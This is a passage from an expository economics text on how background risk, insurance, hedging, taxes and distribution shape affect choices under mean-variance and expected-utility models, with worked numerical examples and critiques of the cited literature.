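Background risk does matter for u(y) = −e^(−y) − e^(−3y). S/σ is a weighted average of 1 and 3, the risk aversion of the two terms, and the weight on 3 grows with σ. At a mean of 1, S/σ rises from 1.58 when σ is 0 to 2.91 when σ is 1. If w = 1, m = 0.1 and s = 0.5, someone with this utility function invests 0.253 without background risk and 0.137 when σ_B is 1.

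What property of u makes the ratio rise? For normal risks, one derivative with respect to the variance v equals half of two derivatives with respect to the mean. Differentiating the ratio with respect to v and then setting v to zero gives

½·r·p·(temperance − r),

where r is absolute risk aversion and p is absolute prudence. For a prudent risk averter, temperance must therefore be at least as large as risk aversion. An equivalent form of the condition is r'' ≥ 2r·r'.

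At larger values of σ, the same calculation shows that S/σ rises if and only if S₃ ≥ S₁, where S₃ is the slope for temperance and S₁ the slope for risk aversion. Decreasing absolute risk aversion gives S₂ ≥ S₁, and decreasing prudence gives S₃ ≥ S₂ by the same argument one derivative higher, so the two conditions together are sufficient. Eichner and Wagener's 2003 article also lists convex absolute risk aversion as sufficient.

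A person with a debt of 100, who gains little from money once they have repaid it, can respond in the opposite way. Let marginal utility be

u'(y) = Φ((100 − y)/10),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. It falls smoothly from almost 1 at a wealth of 70 to almost 0 at 130, so u is increasing and concave everywhere. At a mean of 100,

S/σ = 0.798/√(100 + σ²).

This falls as σ rises, although S itself rises. With w = 100, m = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the person holds 9.9 of the asset. A background risk with a standard deviation of 20 raises the holding to 22.2.

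At the old holding, the background risk increases S from 0.20 to 0.73, but an extra unit of the asset now raises σ by 0.03 instead of 0.25. In terms of utility, the person's wealth already varies across the whole range in which marginal utility falls, so the asset's gains and losses change average marginal utility less.

### Unfair, undesirable and loss-aggravating risks

Economists have also used expected utility theory to study background risks with other shapes. They have defined three properties of u, each covering a different set of background risks.

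Gollier and Pratt (1996), in *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk*, call a person risk vulnerable if every background risk with a zero or negative mean makes them more averse to every other independent risk. Such a background risk also leads them to invest less in a risky asset.

Gollier and Kimball (2018), in *Toward a Systematic Approach to the Economic Effects of Risk*, give an exact test. For every wealth w and every change x,

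u'(w + x)·[r(w + x) − r(w)] ≥ x·u'(w)·r'(w).

Derived risk aversion at w rises if the left side has a non-negative average over the background risk. This holds for every zero-mean risk if and only if the left side, as a function of x, lies on or above its tangent at x = 0, which is the right side. Logarithmic utility satisfies this inequality. Comparing the two sides for small x again gives the condition that temperance is at least as large as risk aversion. A sufficient but not necessary condition for the inequality is that temperance is at least as large as prudence and prudence is at least as large as risk aversion.

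Pratt and Zeckhauser call risk aversion proper if a person who would reject each of two independent risks on its own would also reject one while bearing the other. The background risk can be any risk the person would reject on its own, including one with a positive mean.

The strictest property is standardness, which Kimball (1993) defines in *Standard Risk Aversion*. The definition uses loss-aggravating risks, which raise expected marginal utility and so make a small loss of wealth more painful. A person may welcome some of these risks. Kimball calls a person standard if every loss-aggravating risk also makes any undesirable independent risk more painful. He proved that a risk averter is standard if and only if both absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence decrease with wealth. Standardness implies properness, which implies risk vulnerability.

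Logarithmic utility exhibits standard risk aversion. Suppose someone with this utility and wealth 100 must bear a coin toss that loses 36 or wins g. The toss is unfair if g is at most 36, undesirable if g is at most 56.25, and raises expected marginal utility if g is at most 128.57.

The logarithmic investor in the previous section held 83.3 of an asset that gains 30 or loses 20 per cent relative to the safe one. If they must also bear an independent coin toss that gains g or loses 36, they hold 64.3 when g = 36. They still hold only 64.0 when g = 100, even though the toss then raises their expected wealth to 132 and they are glad to have it. Further losses would reduce utility sharply if the toss lost 36, and the large gain does little to offset that. These numbers are calculated directly from expected utility because two independent coin tosses do not fit a two-moment function.

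Most of this theory concerns adding a background risk to wealth that was previously certain, whereas variance vulnerability also covers increases in an existing background risk. Kimball's results extend to a broad class of such increases. *Standard Risk Aversion and the Demand for Risky Assets*, by Franke, Stapleton and Subrahmanyam, considers investors who can buy a separate claim on each state of the market. It shows that standardness is necessary and sufficient for an increase in background risk to make these investors choose payoffs that vary less with the market.

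### The same properties in mean and variance

All three properties have counterparts in the function W(v, μ), which expresses V in terms of the variance v = σ². With variance on the horizontal axis, the slope of an indifference curve is

β = −W_v/W_μ = S/(2σ).

The best holding satisfies 2αs²β = m, so a change in background risk makes the investor buy less exactly when it raises β at the old holding. If the variance of B rises slightly and its mean also rises, whether the investor buys less depends on how much the mean rises.

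| Rise in the mean of B | Condition for the investor to buy less |
|---|---|
| None | β rises with v, so S/σ rises with σ |
| Just enough to keep utility constant | W is quasi-concave |
| Just enough to keep marginal utility constant | W is concave |

The condition in the second row follows because utility stays constant along an indifference curve, and quasi-concavity means that these curves are convex in variance and mean. In the third row, W_μ stays constant, so β rises exactly when W_v falls. The mean must rise by −W_μv/W_μμ for each unit of variance, and W_v then changes at the rate W_vv − (W_μv)²/W_μμ. For a risk averter, this rate is zero or negative under the earlier condition for concavity, W_μμ·W_vv ≥ (W_μv)². (The table ignores borderline cases in which the holding stays the same.)

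If the mean rises by less than in the table, the investor is poorer, and decreasing absolute risk aversion then keeps β at least as high as in the table's case. Adding decreasing absolute risk aversion to the three conditions gives the mean-variance versions of risk vulnerability, properness and standardness. In *Tempering effects of (dependent) background risks*, Eichner and Wagener (2012) find that simple conditions on the slope determine the response to each of the same three kinds of increase.

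Lajeri-Chaherli identified the mean-variance version of properness in 2002. One line shows why it implies variance vulnerability. Along an indifference curve β changes at the rate β_v + β·β_μ, so if W is quasi-concave and β_μ ≤ 0,

β_v ≥ −β·β_μ ≥ 0.

For normal risks, quasi-concavity becomes r'' ≥ r·r' as the variance v shrinks to zero, where r is absolute risk aversion. Gollier and Pratt call this condition local properness and proved that it is sufficient for risk vulnerability if r is decreasing. Variance vulnerability requires only r'' ≥ 2r·r' at the same point, which is weaker when r' is negative.

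Eichner (2008), in *Mean Variance Vulnerability*, equates risk vulnerability with a slope that falls as the mean increases and rises as the variance increases. This slope must be β rather than S, because S rises with variance even under exponential utility, where background risk has no effect on risk-taking.

Eichner (2005), in *Comparative statics of properness in two-moment decision models*, derives the link between quasi-concavity and a rising S/σ but makes two mistakes in stating the results. The main proposition has the slope increasing in μ, although the article assumes decreasing absolute risk aversion, which makes it decrease. Eichner also treats a rising S/σ as equivalent to convexity of S in σ. Convexity is sufficient, because S is zero at σ = 0, but it is not necessary. If

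S = σ³/(1 + σ²),

then S/σ = σ²/(1 + σ²) always rises, but S is concave once σ exceeds √3. The utility function −e^(−y) − e^(−3y) provides an example from expected utility. At a mean of 1 and with normal risks, S becomes concave when σ passes about 0.77, although S/σ keeps rising. Eichner's claim that investors reduce their holdings only if S is convex is therefore wrong.

### Does properness carry over from expected utility?

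The literature disagrees about properness. Guo and colleagues repeat Lajeri's 2002 result as an equivalence with Pratt and Zeckhauser's concept. But Lajeri's later article, *Proper and Standard Risk Aversion in Two-Moment Decision Models* (2004), concludes that expected utility and mean-variance preferences are compatible for standard risk aversion but not for proper risk aversion.

Logarithmic utility illustrates the difficulty. It is standard and therefore proper, but with a fair-coin seed its W is not even quasi-concave, because the indifference curves μ = √(c² + v) are concave in variance. Standardness avoids this problem if it is defined as decreasing risk aversion and decreasing prudence, because S₁ and S₂ then fall as μ rises for every seed. The two concepts of properness still differ when the risks are normal, because mean-variance properness concerns only normal background risks,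 while Pratt and Zeckhauser's concept covers undesirable risks of every shape.

The prediction can even reverse when risks are not normally distributed. Wagener proved that, for normal risks, standardness makes investors reduce their holdings when background risk increases, and Eichner (2005) extends this result to all elliptical distributions. The extension is valid if standardness means that W is concave and has decreasing absolute risk aversion, but not if standardness refers to u.

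Suppose a point is drawn at random from a circle centred at zero. The asset's return is its mean plus a multiple of one coordinate, and the background risk is a multiple of the other. An investor with exponential utility, k = 0.01, m = 0.05 and s = 0.25 holds 80.8 of the asset without the background risk and 99.6 when σ_B is 100. The two risks are uncorrelated, but the asset has its worst returns only when the background risk is close to zero. Exponential utility is a borderline case of standardness, but the holding also rises for nearby utility functions with strictly decreasing risk aversion and prudence.

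### When the risks move together

A worker who owns shares in their employer may lose wages and savings in the same recession. Let c be the covariance between R and B. The variance of final wealth becomes

σ² = α²s² + σ_B² + 2αc,

and an extra unit of the asset raises σ by (αs² + c)/σ. We assume that this is positive at the optimum. The best holding is then

α = (m/s²)/(S/σ) − c/s².

The second term is a hedge. If c is negative, the asset tends to do well when background income is low, so the investor holds more of it. For jointly normal risks, B is the sum of (c/s²)·(R − m) and a remainder independent of R, so the investor in effect already owns c/s² units of the asset and subtracts them from the total they want.

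For exponential utility with k = 0.01, m = 0.05 and s = 0.25, the formula is α = 80 − 16c. The table shows how the holding depends on the correlation and the size of the background risk.

| Correlation between R and B | Holding when σ_B = 20 | Holding when σ_B = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 104 | 116 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 56 | 44 |

When the correlation stays the same, a larger background risk changes these holdings only because the covariance grows with σ_B. If the covariance stays fixed instead, an increase in σ_B affects only σ, and the earlier condition on S/σ determines the response. Eichner states that the 2005 result holds the covariance fixed.

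What if the covariance rises while s and σ_B stay the same? This makes the asset a worse hedge and raises total risk. To combine the two effects, we differentiate m − (S/σ)·(αs² + c) with respect to c. The investor never buys more if

1 − h + h·(σS_σ/S) ≥ 0, where h = α(αs² + c)/σ².

The number h is the asset's share of total variance, counting half of the covariance term. If h is at most 1, it is enough that S does not fall as σ rises. Guo and colleagues' survey gives this condition and credits it to Eichner and Wagener's 2009 article. The survey states it for all parameter values, but the proof assumes that αc + σ_B² is not negative, or equivalently that h ≤ 1.

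When the covariance is strongly negative, h can exceed 1, and the person with a debt of 100 is then a counterexample. With w = 73, m = 0.17, s = 0.25 and σ_B = 20, raising the correlation from −0.9 to −0.7 increases the holding from about 159 to 163, although S rises with σ. The weaker hedge exposes this person to more total risk, which lowers S/σ enough to outweigh the reduced benefit of hedging. If the covariance can take any value, h has no upper limit, and only an elasticity of at least one guarantees that a higher covariance reduces risk-taking. This is the same condition as for a larger independent background risk.

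The survey also equates its condition with partial relative prudence below 1. Exponential utility is again a counterexample, because the holding always falls as c rises.

Evidence on wages fits the usual prediction. König and Longmuir (2025) find that when the unexplained variance of German investors' wages is one standard deviation higher, the share of risky investments in their portfolios is 3 percentage points lower. This could reflect variance vulnerability, but a positive correlation between wages and the market would also reduce the share, even under exponential utility.

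## What do the results predict for firms, insurance and taxes?

Firms and householders face versions of Tobin's choice between a safe and a risky asset. A firm that sets its output before it knows the price takes a risk proportional to that output, and a householder takes a risk proportional to the fraction of a possible loss left uninsured. The earlier results apply to both once we know how much each unit of risk adds to the mean.

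### The competitive firm

A firm chooses output q before it learns the price P, which has mean P̄ and standard deviation s. Production costs c(q), marginal cost c'(q) rises with output, and there is also a fixed cost F. Profit is

Pq − c(q) − F,

which satisfies the location-scale condition, as noted earlier. Mean profit is μ = P̄q − c(q) − F, and its standard deviation is σ = sq. Another unit of output adds P̄ − c'(q) to the mean and s to the standard deviation. At the best output, therefore,

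P̄ − c'(q) = S·s.

If the firm could sell at P̄ for certain, it would expand until marginal cost reached P̄. A risk-averse firm stops earlier because its S is positive. Sandmo (1971) derived this result from expected utility in *On the theory of the competitive firm under price uncertainty*, and Hawawini (1978) presented the theory graphically in *A mean-standard deviation exposition of the theory of the firm under uncertainty*. Rising marginal cost bends the opportunity line into a curve that peaks at the certainty output, and an upward-sloping indifference curve can touch this curve only to the left of the peak.

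Suppose that c(q) = q²/2, the price is normal with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the owner has exponential utility with k = 0.25. Then S = kσ = 0.5q, and the condition becomes 10 − q = q. The firm produces 5, half of what it would produce if the price were fixed at 10. Without a fixed cost, mean profit is 37.5 and the certainty equivalent is 25. An output of 10 would raise mean profit to 50 but reduce the certainty equivalent to zero.

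Fixed costs do not affect the output of a firm that knows its price, as long as it stays in business. Under uncertainty they can. A higher F moves the opportunity curve straight down, which Meyer and Robison treat as a pure income effect. Differentiating the condition for the best output gives

dq/dF = s·S_μ/(c'' + s²C),

where C is again the convexity of the indifference curve. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion S_μ is negative, so a higher fixed cost cuts output. For example, let the price be 8 or 12 with equal chances, and let an owner with logarithmic utility have no other wealth. Output is 9.3 without a fixed cost and 8.2 with a fixed cost of 30. The exponential firm produces 5 in either case.

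In *Price Uncertainty and the Long Run Equilibrium of the Competitive Firm*, Pope and Paris extend the analysis to the long run, when firms can enter or leave the industry. With a fixed cost of 25, the exponential firm has a mean profit of 12.5 but a certainty equivalent of zero, so its owner is indifferent between producing and staying out. If all potential entrants are like this firm, entry stops while expected profits are still positive. An observer could mistake these profits, which compensate owners for risk, for a sign of weak competition.

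A bank can face the same problem. Broll, Guo, Welzel and Wong (2015) model a bank that buys risky assets with deposits and a required proportion of equity, which is more expensive. Guo and colleagues add a background risk to this model. The expected return minus the cost of funds takes the place of the mean price. A stricter capital requirement raises the cost of funds, so a bank with decreasing absolute risk aversion holds fewer risky assets.

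### Selling output forward

Now let the firm sell an amount h in advance at a known forward price f. Write x = q − h for the output it leaves exposed to the market price. Profit becomes

[f·q − c(q) − F] + x·(P − f).

The bracket contains no risk and does not depend on x. For any x, a larger bracket gives the firm more money for certain, so the firm chooses the output at which c'(q) = f. Its risk aversion and its beliefs about the future price affect only x. This argument assumes only that the owner prefers more money to less, so it holds for any distribution of P and even without expected utility.

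The choice of x is Tobin's problem again, with the bracketed term as safe wealth and P − f as the excess return. For the exponential firm, x = (P̄ − f)/(ks²), which equals 10 − f here.

| Forward price | Output | Sold forward | Left exposed | Certainty equivalent before fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 41 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| 11 | 11 | 12 | −1 | 61 |

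When the forward price equals the mean price of 10, the firm hedges completely and produces as much as it would under certainty. At a forward price of 9, it accepts some risk because hedging costs 1 per unit on average. At a forward price of 11, it sells more forward than it produces. A firm twice as risk averse would produce the same amount at each forward price but have half the exposure. Using expected utility, Feder, Just and Schmitz (1980) found in *Futures Markets and the Theory of the Firm under Price Uncertainty* that production depends only on the futures price and input costs.

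A negative x reverses the shape of the profit distribution, as short selling does. This causes little trouble here, because a risk averter chooses a positive x only if P̄ exceeds f and a negative x only if P̄ is below f.

Meyer and Robison (1988), in *Hedging Under Output Price Randomness*, reworked this model in terms of mean and standard deviation, which simplified some proofs and made the results more intuitive. But Meyer reports that while they could present certain propositions graphically, they could rederive others only with considerable effort. He explains that, in general, mean-variance analysis benefits from having only two dimensions, while expected utility has more concepts to draw on. Many of these, such as general stochastic dominance, had no mean-variance translation.

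A firm's output is independent of its attitude to risk only if its futures contract tracks its own selling price. In *Futures hedging with basis risk and expectation dependence*, Broll, Welzel and Wong consider a firm whose selling price can differ from the final price of its futures contract, perhaps because the contract covers another grade of the commodity. The risk of such a difference is called basis risk. If the difference averages zero and the futures price is unbiased, the firm produces less than it would without basis risk.

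Suppose the basis risk in the exponential example is normal with standard deviation 1. If it is independent of the final futures price, the firm still sells all its output forward, since trading more contracts cannot reduce the remaining risk. Output falls from 10 to 8. If the basis risk is instead independent of the firm's own selling price, each contract adds some basis risk, so the firm produces 8.3 and hedges only 80 per cent of that. Both calculations use normality because two separate risks now affect profit.

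### How much insurance?

Broll and colleagues compare full hedging at an unbiased price with Jan Mossin's 1968 result that a risk averter buys full insurance at an actuarially fair premium, one equal to the expected loss. The reasoning is indeed the same. Suppose a person with wealth A may suffer a loss Z with mean L and standard deviation s. Full cover costs Q, and a policy that covers part of every loss costs the same part of Q. If the person leaves a share b uninsured, final wealth is

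y = (A − Q) + b·(Q − Z).

Full insurance is the safe asset, b is the amount of risk taken, and its average reward is the premium loading, Q − L. The best choice satisfies

S = (Q − L)/s.

At a fair premium, the right side is zero, and so is b. At a loaded premium, every risk-averse person with smooth utility keeps some of the risk, just as every such investor buys some of an asset with a positive expected excess return. If the loading is high enough, the person buys no insurance.

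Suppose a house worth 50 burns down with probability 0.1, so the expected loss is 5, and full cover costs 6. An owner with logarithmic utility and total wealth of 100 insures 64 per cent of the loss. With wealth of 200, the same owner would insure only 27 per cent, and with more than 270 would buy no insurance. Cover falls as wealth rises because absolute risk aversion is decreasing. But richer people tend to own more valuable houses. If the value of the house and the premium double along with wealth, the insured share stays at 64 per cent because relative risk aversion is constant.

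For liability insurance, however, Sinn (1982), in *Human wealth and liability insurance*, finds that a person with decreasing absolute risk aversion may buy more cover as wealth rises, and that some risk-averse people buy none even at a fair premium. A limit on what a court can take from a debtor could produce both results. Suppose a driver with logarithmic utility has a one-in-ten chance of causing damage of 500, the fair premium is 50, and the law lets everyone keep at least 20. With wealth of 100, going uninsured has a certainty equivalent of 85, while full cover leaves only 50. With wealth of 1,000, going uninsured has a certainty equivalent of 933, while full cover leaves 950. The poorer driver's premium would mostly cover damage that the victims would otherwise bear. The legal limit also stops final wealth from being linear in the damage, so the location-scale condition fails.

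Battermann, Broll and Wahl (2002), in *Insurance demand and the elasticity of risk aversion*, apply the earlier condition for spread to losses that become more variable while their mean and the premium stay the same. Cover rises if σS_σ/S is above −1, as it always is under decreasing absolute risk aversion, and falls if it is below −1. To show that every case is possible, they offer the function μ/(θ + σ)². Smooth utility requires the slope S to be zero at σ = 0, but this function's slope is 2μ/(θ + σ), which is not zero there. The example therefore violates one of the article's own assumptions, and it does not show that an expected utility maximiser would buy less insurance when risk increases.

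A higher premium has two effects. It increases the reward for leaving risk uninsured, but it also makes the buyer poorer. The uninsured share rises if

1 + (1 − b)·s·S_μ ≥ 0.

Decreasing absolute risk aversion makes the second term negative, so here it works against the usual prediction. Suppose someone with constant relative risk aversion of 5 has a 0.1 probability of losing their entire wealth of 100. They insure 78.4 per cent of the loss if full cover costs 50, and 79.9 per cent if it costs 70. The example relies on a ruinous loss and premiums of five to seven times the expected loss, so demand for ordinary policies is unlikely to rise with price.

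A fall in the expected loss at an unchanged premium is simpler to analyse because it raises the reward for keeping risk without changing A − Q. Cover therefore always falls under decreasing absolute risk aversion. In their 2014 article, Eichner and Wagener give a single condition for both changes, which is that the elasticity of risk aversion with respect to expected wealth exceeds −1. If this elasticity means μS_μ/S, the condition is enough for the premium case whenever expected wealth exceeds the total loading paid.

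Their article revisits *Insurance demand and first order risk increases under (μ,σ)-preferences* (Bonilla and Ruiz, 2014), which reports an unambiguous effect of a higher expected loss without any such restriction. In the problem here, the effect depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium stays fixed, a higher expected loss makes a person with exponential utility buy more cover. If the insurer charges a fixed percentage above the expected loss, the loading rises too, and the same person buys less.

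### Taxes on gains, profits and wealth

A tax can increase risk-taking when the state shares losses as well as gains. Suppose the safe rate is zero and the state takes a share t of every gain on the risky asset and refunds the same share of every loss. The tax multiplies the asset's mean m and standard deviation s by 1 − t, so by the earlier scaling argument every investor buys 1/(1 − t) times as much.

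A tax on all final wealth, including the safe part, multiplies both μ and σ by 1 − t. The opportunity line keeps its slope but starts lower, at (1 − t)w. Relative risk aversion then determines the response, as it did when wealth changed. The table applies both taxes to the three investors from the earlier section, with w = 100, m = 0.05 and s = 0.25.

| Amount in the risky asset | Logarithmic, fair coin | Exponential, normal | Quadratic, any shape |
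|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 83.3 | 80.0 | 76.9 |
| 20% tax on gains, with refunds for losses | 104.2 | 100.0 | 96.2 |
| 20% tax on final wealth | 83.3 | 100.0 | 115.4 |

The refund is essential. If the state taxes gains at 20 per cent but refunds nothing, the logarithmic investor's holding falls to 41.7.

A tax on profits affects Sandmo's firm in the same way that the wealth tax affects an investor. With refunds for losses, a 50 per cent tax halves both the owner's reward and the owner's risk from each unit of output. The firm with exponential utility raises output from 5 to 6.7. An owner with constant relative risk aversion and no other wealth would leave output unchanged.

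Frøseth studies an annual wealth tax on the market value of everything an investor owns, and compares it to the state taking a proportional stake in the portfolio. Most of the resulting neutrality claims do not depend on the location-scale condition.

| What the wealth tax leaves unchanged | What the result requires of returns or preferences |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of wealth relative to its mean | Finite variance |
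| Sharpe ratio of every portfolio | Finite variance |
| Price an investor would pay for a share | Nothing, if the tax does not affect the share's returns |
| Division of wealth among all assets | Constant relative risk aversion |
| Slope of the line of choices, as a guide to every investor's decision | A location-scale family |

With several risky assets, the result in the last row requires returns that are elliptical or close to elliptical, as shown earlier. The tax does not change which portfolio has the highest Sharpe ratio, but for general return distributions an expected utility maximiser may not want to hold that portfolio.

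Frøseth's continuous-time version contains a mistake. In this version, the tax lowers the mean return of every portfolio by the same amount and leaves its standard deviation unchanged. The tax moves the investor to a lower part of the diagram but does not move the indifference curves, so the slope at the new point is the same only if S does not depend on μ. Frøseth argues that the curves move down too, and concludes that no investor with mean-variance preferences changes portfolio. That conclusion is correct for the rule μ − (γ/2)σ², which Frøseth uses in the derivation, but not for every function of mean and standard deviation.

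Neutrality also requires the state to tax all assets at the same rate on their market value, and actual wealth taxes often do not. In Norway, according to Frøseth, most substantial investors own listed shares through holding companies, which the tax authorities assess at book value. Even a small difference in tax treatment can change what investors hold. If a 1 per cent wealth tax exempts the safe asset, the logarithmic investor's risky holding falls from 83.3 to 66.2, because the tax takes about a fifth of the risky asset's expected excess return but only a hundredth of its risk.

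## How far do the two models diverge when distributions differ in shape?

Economists often model incomes, wealth and share prices with distributions that do not form a location-scale family. A function of mean and variance may then have badly shaped indifference curves, or may only approximate expected utility. The error depends mainly on how large the risk is relative to wealth and how severe the worst losses are.

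### Lognormal wealth

Wealth y is lognormal if ln y has a normal distribution. Lognormal wealth is never negative, so expected logarithmic utility exists, which is not true of normal wealth. If ln y has mean a and variance b², then

μ = e^(a + b²/2) and 1 + σ²/μ² = e^(b²).

With logarithmic utility, expected utility is simply a. Solving the two equations for a gives

V(σ, μ) = ln μ − ½·ln(1 + σ²/μ²),

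and the slope of the indifference curves is

S = −V_σ/V_μ = μσ/(μ² + 2σ²).

Feldstein (1969), in *Mean-Variance Analysis in the Theory of Liquidity Preference and Portfolio Selection*, used this case to criticise mean-variance analysis. V rises with μ and falls with σ, as it should. But along an indifference curve the slope changes at the rate

d²μ/dσ² = μ(μ² + σ²)(μ² − 2σ²)/(μ² + 2σ²)³,

which becomes negative once σ exceeds μ/√2, or about 0.71μ. From there on the curve bends the wrong way. Its slope is never greater than 0.354, the value at the turning point.

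A point of tangency then no longer reliably identifies the best choice. Suppose someone can choose any lognormal prospect on the line μ = 100 + 0.3σ. The line is tangent to an indifference curve at σ = 44.5, where the certainty equivalent is 105.5. The certainty equivalent then falls to 99.9 at σ = 206 before rising again, passing 105.5 at about σ = 390. If the line extends beyond that point, the best choice is the riskiest prospect available. If the slope of the line is greater than 0.354, there is no point of tangency, and the person always chooses the riskiest prospect.

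Feldstein illustrated the problem with one safe and one risky asset, an example that drew a strong reply. A mixture of cash and a lognormal asset is not lognormal, because final wealth cannot fall below the cash. But all such mixtures satisfy the location-scale condition, as do the choices of Tobin's investor, so a different V with convex indifference curves applies. In *Compatibility of Expected Utility and µ/σ Approaches to Risk*, Boyle and Conniffe attribute this objection to Bierwag (1974), Mayshar's *A Note on Feldstein's Criticism of Mean-Variance Analysis* (1978), and Meyer's 1987 article, although some of these make it only implicitly. Feldstein published a one-page answer to Mayshar in the same journal issue.

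Suppose the safe rate is zero, initial wealth is 100, and the lognormal asset has a mean return of 15 per cent and a standard deviation of 50 per cent. The choices lie on the same line as before, with slope 0.3. Feldstein's curves imply an investment of 88.9, while maximising expected logarithmic utility directly gives about 81.5. Investing 88.9 instead of 81.5 reduces the certainty equivalent by only about 0.05. But following the curves to σ = 390 would mean borrowing 680 to hold 780 of the asset. A 13 per cent fall, with a probability of about one third, would then wipe out the investor's wealth. An investor with logarithmic utility would not accept any chance of losing everything, so the corner solution comes from applying the wrong function.

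In 1974, Edwin Elton and Martin Gruber assumed that the portfolios themselves were lognormal and proposed comparing the points where the frontier of available portfolios is tangent to an indifference curve. Boyle and Conniffe point out that this is not enough, because a straight frontier can cross back over the curve it touched and reach higher ones. The tangency point is certain to be best only if the frontier bends more sharply than the concave part of the indifference curve, or ends before it can cross back.

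### Distributions that a transformation makes location-scale

Boyle and Conniffe extend the lognormal case to any prospect x for which some increasing, concave function h(x) belongs to a location-scale family, provided utility is also concave as a function of h(x). For lognormal prospects, h is the logarithm. The logarithm also works for the Pareto distribution, a common model of high incomes, because the log of a Pareto variable has a shifted exponential distribution.

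Under these conditions, V always rises with μ and falls with σ. To see why, let y = h(x) have mean μ* and standard deviation σ*. By the earlier results, expected utility rises with μ* and falls with σ*. Raising σ with μ fixed lowers μ* and raises σ*, and both changes reduce expected utility. Raising μ with σ fixed has the opposite effects. The best choice therefore lies on the mean-variance efficient frontier.

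For the logarithm, the condition on utility requires u to be concave in ln x. The derivative of u with respect to ln x is x·u'(x), which falls with x exactly when relative risk aversion is at least one. This excludes √x, but the exclusion is unnecessary for lognormal prospects. Multiplying a lognormal prospect by independent lognormal noise with mean 1 produces another lognormal prospect with the same mean and a larger variance. This is a mean-preserving spread, so every risk averter dislikes it.

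Other properties of V survive only for moderate risks. If relative risk aversion is a constant ρ, the certainty equivalent of a lognormal prospect is μ·(1 + σ²/μ²)^(−ρ/2), and

S = ρμσ/[μ² + (1 + ρ)σ²].

| Property | Location-scale family | Lognormal prospects, constant ρ |
|---|---|---|
| V rises with μ and falls with σ | Yes | Yes |
| S stays constant when μ and σ rise in proportion | Yes | Yes |
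| Indifference curves are convex | Yes | Only if σ < μ/√(1 + ρ) |
| S falls as μ rises | Yes | Only if σ < μ/√(1 + ρ) |
| S rises with σ at a fixed mean | Yes | Only if σ < μ/√(1 + ρ) |

If the standard deviation of final wealth is a fifth of its mean, as it might be after a year in a share fund, all five properties hold unless ρ is 24 or more. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the last three already fail at ρ = 3.

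The indifference curves bend the wrong way here because the relationship between the moments of wealth and those of its logarithm is curved. Meyer instead explains Feldstein's result by the fact that a concave u need not be concave in ln x. That cannot be the reason here, because logarithmic utility is linear in ln x and utility with ρ = 3 is strictly concave in it, yet both produce these curves.

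### What skewness adds

Skewness, the third moment of the seed variable, is positive when the long tail consists of gains and negative when it consists of losses. Every prospect in the next table has a mean of 104 and a standard deviation of 40.

| Prospect | Skewness | Certainty equivalent for u = ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 24 with probability 0.2; 124 with probability 0.8 | −1.5 | 89.29 |
| Uniform | 0 | 95.37 |
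| Fair coin: 64 or 144 | 0 | 96.00 |
| Lognormal | 1.2 | 97.07 |
| 84 with probability 0.8; 184 with probability 0.2 | 1.5 | 98.26 |
| Pareto | 8.4 | 99.66 |

The certainty equivalents differ by more than 10, and much of the gap comes from the low payoff of 24 in the first prospect. Adding skewness to the mean and variance is not always enough to determine a prospect's value either, since the uniform prospect and the coin toss have the same skewness but different values.

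Until 2010, economists who studied a preference for skewness mostly assumed a cubic utility function or cut off a Taylor series after the third term. *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation* (Chiu, 2010) instead gives a condition on the distributions, skewness comparability. This condition is necessary and sufficient for every decision maker's preferences over the distributions to depend only on their means, variances and third moments. Location-scale families are the special case in which all the distributions have the same skewness.

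Chiu also proves that all prospects with two possible payoffs are skewness comparable with one another. A short calculation shows how this works for two such prospects, A and B, with the same mean and variance. The differences between their probabilities are weights on four payoffs, and these weights give zero when applied to a constant, to y and to y². Only one set of weights does so, apart from its scale, and it measures the third derivative. Therefore

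E[u(A)] − E[u(B)] = (1/6)·(third central moment of A − third central moment of B)·u'''(ξ),

where ξ is some level of wealth between the lowest and highest payoffs. If u''' is positive, the prospect with the larger third moment is better. Every prudent person, and not just someone with logarithmic utility, therefore ranks the three two-payoff prospects in the table in the order shown.

Many textbook models of insurance, crime and investment have only two outcomes, so this result covers much theory that the location-scale condition does not. It may also help to explain gambling. Chiu cites studies of horse-race betting and American state lotteries which suggest that gamblers like skewness rather than risk itself. A progressive tax reduces skewness because it makes after-tax income a concave function of pre-tax income. Other things equal, this makes a risky investment less attractive to someone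 who likes large gains.

### Do share returns have a common shape?

Whether a group of real prospects satisfies the location-scale condition is partly an empirical question. Meyer and Robert Rasche tested it on portfolios of American shares, using the single-index model described earlier. In that model, returns differ only in location and scale if the assets' own risks, divided by their betas, all have the same distribution.

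They estimated the riskless rate and the betas from separate data, used an index from the Center for Research in Security Prices to represent the market, and calculated each portfolio's rescaled own risk in each month. They then compared the portfolios' distributions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the share of each portfolio's observations at or below every level. The statistic D is the largest gap between any two portfolios' shares at the same level, and a large D is evidence against a common distribution. The published article, *Sufficient Conditions for Expected Utility to Imply Mean-Standard Deviation Rankings* (Meyer and Rasche, 1992), uses the same procedure.

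In what he calls a loose summary of the results in the 1988 working paper, Meyer reports that, at a 20 per cent significance level, the test did not reject the location-scale condition with 50 or fewer monthly observations but rejected it with 100 or more. A version with an extra parameter, which lets an asset's own risk vary separately from its beta, was not rejected even with 150 observations. That version does not satisfy the condition, but Meyer considers it similar enough to conclude that expected utility and mean-variance analysis would not produce significantly different efficient sets.

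Non-rejection is weak evidence because, in small samples, the test can detect only large differences. With two independent samples of 50, the test rejects at the 20 per cent level only if the gap D exceeds about 21 percentage points. With 100 observations each, the threshold is still about 15 points. Meyer and Rasche found that the condition was not rejected in small samples but was rejected in larger ones, as would happen if it were false but roughly right.

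Meyer acknowledges that imprecise estimates make non-rejection more likely, but argues that mean-variance methods are then safe because any difference from expected utility is not statistically significant. This inference is too strong, because a statistically insignificant difference can matter a great deal to an investor. The logistic distribution is a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal. When the two have the same mean and standard deviation, their cumulative probabilities differ by at most about 2.3 percentage points, and two samples would each need about 4,400 monthly observations for the rejection threshold to fall that low. Yet for someone with exponential utility and k = 0.05, a normal prospect with mean 104 and standard deviation 40 is worth 64, while the logistic prospect with the same mean and standard deviation has an expected utility of minus infinity.

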